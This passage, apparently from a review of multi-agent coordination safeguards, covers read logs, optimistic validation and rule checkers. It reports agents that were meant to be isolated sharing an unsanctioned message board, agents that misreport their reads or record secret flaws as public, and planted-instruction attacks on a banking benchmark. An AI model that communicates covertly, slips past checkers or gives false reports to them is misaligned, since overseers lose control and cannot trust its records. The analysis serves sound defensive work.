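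Mraz and colleagues propose recording footprints in the agent's context and local files, in the plan and task status held by the software that assigns the work, and in outside systems such as databases. Since footprints are hard to predict, they suggest recording everything the agent observes through its tool calls and task inputs. This record includes material the agent ignored, which causes unnecessary conflicts, but it should miss little that the agent used. Searches would also count as reads, which is how databases handle phantoms.

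This is a proposal for future software. In the Django refactoring described earlier, the planner identified the missing dependencies only after a run had failed and it was given the failed plan back. Its new plan worked and ran 1.23 times as fast as doing the tasks in sequence.

Some of what an agent relies on doesn't look like data, such as policies and the meanings of tool outputs. *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (Mozafari, 2026) describes a compliance agent that gathers evidence about a vendor under one policy, then pauses for a person's approval. During the pause, operators publish a stricter policy and change what a tool's risk score means. When the agent resumes, it can combine findings made under both policies and interpret the score as the opposite of what it means, even if every database read was consistent.

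Mozafari examined 54 popular open-source projects whose agents can save their work and resume later. Four had no visible protection against such changes, although this doesn't show that anything went wrong. Mozafari's own software saves the versions of policies, prompts and tools along with the agent's work and rejects incompatible combinations. But the software doesn't infer which versions are compatible, so somebody has to declare that.

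Optimistic validation checks that nothing in an agent's log of reads has changed, so it can miss a conflict when a read isn't logged. In the example of the two backups, agent 2 must know that x exists before it deletes y, but it checks with a shell command that the system doesn't log, so its log contains only y. Agent 1 then deletes x. When agent 2 asks to delete y, the logged version of y is still current, so validation passes and no backup is left. A checker that tested the written rule at that moment would still refuse, because it would look up both backups itself. Complete logs therefore matter most for dependencies that no written rule covers.

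As mentioned earlier, Khan (2026) found in *S-Bus* that the software of that name, which records each request an agent makes to fetch a shared item, missed 74% of agents' reads. That figure is for a log covering only a single step at a time, and it ranged from 51% to 84% across ten kinds of programming task. Most of the missing items were ones the agent had fetched earlier and still had in its context. When Khan kept the log for the whole session, it covered 99.8% of references.

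That is encouraging, but referencing an item is not the same as using it. In another experiment, agents listed the items they had used at each step. A human reviewer judged 49% of the claimed uses wrong, and a language model judged 32% wrong. Agents' own reports are therefore a poor substitute for a log.

Correcting the log doesn't correct the agent's text either. In a test designed to be difficult, Khan's software detected unlogged references and fetched the current versions, but didn't make the model redo its work. The results were as corrupt as with no protection in all 20 trials, because the log was current but the agent's text was still based on the old values.

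### Routes around the checker

The proofs also assume that agents can affect one another or the system only through channels the designers know about. Such an assumption can be wrong, as an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents "meant to be fully isolated from one another" shared an unsanctioned message board.

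METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, focused on 7 to 13 July and left out related events before and after. Its data lacked a small fraction of the agents' communication. The transcripts were so long that the three investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. These limits affect the exact counts more than the basic finding. The incident did not test step approval or shared budgets, so it provides little evidence about how often agents would get around them.

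In the formal model of Agentic Redux, agents cannot send each other messages. If real agents found a way to do so, the proof that the invariants hold would still apply, because it allows agents to propose anything for any reason. However, the proof that each agent sees only its own part of the state would no longer apply. In the application to security flaws, an agent working with one company could then learn about an unpublished flaw in another company's software. Validation also can't take a hidden message into account, because the read is not recorded, and a record such as "has read secrets" does not pass to an agent that receives the secret this way.

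Unrecorded writes are worse, because they can break any rule. For example, a ledger can't limit purchases made with a payment card that isn't connected to it, even if it reserves money correctly for the other cards.

### Agents that err and agents that misreport

Lyu and colleagues distinguish mandatory control, in which the software imposes a remedy, from advisory control, in which the software informs the agent and lets it decide what to do. Agentic Redux uses mandatory control, so its invariants hold whatever agents propose.

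CoAgent is largely advisory, and its guarantee depends on three assumptions about agents. First, each agent must be able to complete its task correctly when running alone. Second, it must act only through registered tools with declared footprints and read every notification before its next action. Third, when it receives a notification, it must correctly judge whether the change affects its plan and redo exactly the work that depended on the old value.

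The 5% rate at which agents misjudged notifications comes from only 100 trials, so the true rate for that inexpensive model could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If each conflict carried a 5% risk and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 conflicts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. After a mistake, CoAgent's software would still automatically put misplaced writes in the right order and hold back irreversible actions, but the agent could leave a bad value in place, such as the wrong image on a canary.

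An agent that misreports is harder to guard against. CoAgent can't distinguish an agent that has judged a change irrelevant from one that deliberately ignores it, since both do nothing. S-Bus assumes that agents don't forge their lists of reads or the version numbers they send. Khan plans to add signatures, but a signature proves who sent a statement, not that it is true.

Agentic Redux has a similar weakness wherever a rule depends on outside facts. The embargo rule and the patch rule both make an exception for flaws that are already public, so if an agent wrongly records a secret flaw as public, both allow the system to publish it. The invariants still hold for the recorded state, which is all the theorem guarantees. Agentic Redux relies on the surrounding software to make sure the record is true.

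| Guarantee | If an agent makes a mistake | If an agent gives false information |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules tested on the resulting state | Holds | Fails if a rule depends on facts that the agent supplies |
| A budget with an enforced ledger | Holds | Fails if the agent sets its own charges |
| Validation against a log of reads | Holds for the logged reads | Holds only if other software keeps the log |
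| CoAgent's notifications | Fails if the agent dismisses a change that matters | Fails, because nothing checks the agent's judgment |

### What a partial guarantee is worth

Even with these gaps, an enforced rule reduces what people have to review. If a ledger enforces the budget, a reviewer doesn't have to add up the purchases of 50 agents before approving the next purchase and can concentrate on whether it makes sense.

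A few rules can also cover many dangers. *NOMOS* examined nine goals that attackers pursue in a banking benchmark by planting instructions for an agent, and three rules covered the harmful calls in all nine. For seven of the goals, the check was whether the user had named the target of the change, such as the recipient of a transfer.

Rules can still catch some violations when information is incomplete. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a checker that relies on a store of facts about an organization, such as its outside contacts and documents. Detection fell as the researchers removed facts, but the checker still detected 20% of violations with no facts left, because some rules needed only information about the current session. It raised no false alarms, no matter how many facts were removed.

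The checker can safely save people effort only if they know what they still have to review themselves. The nine rules on security flaws cover matters such as timing, confidentiality and identification numbers, but not whether a report describes the flaw correctly. An "approved" mark in the log means only that none of the nine rules failed. A reviewer who treats it as general approval may publish an inaccurate report.
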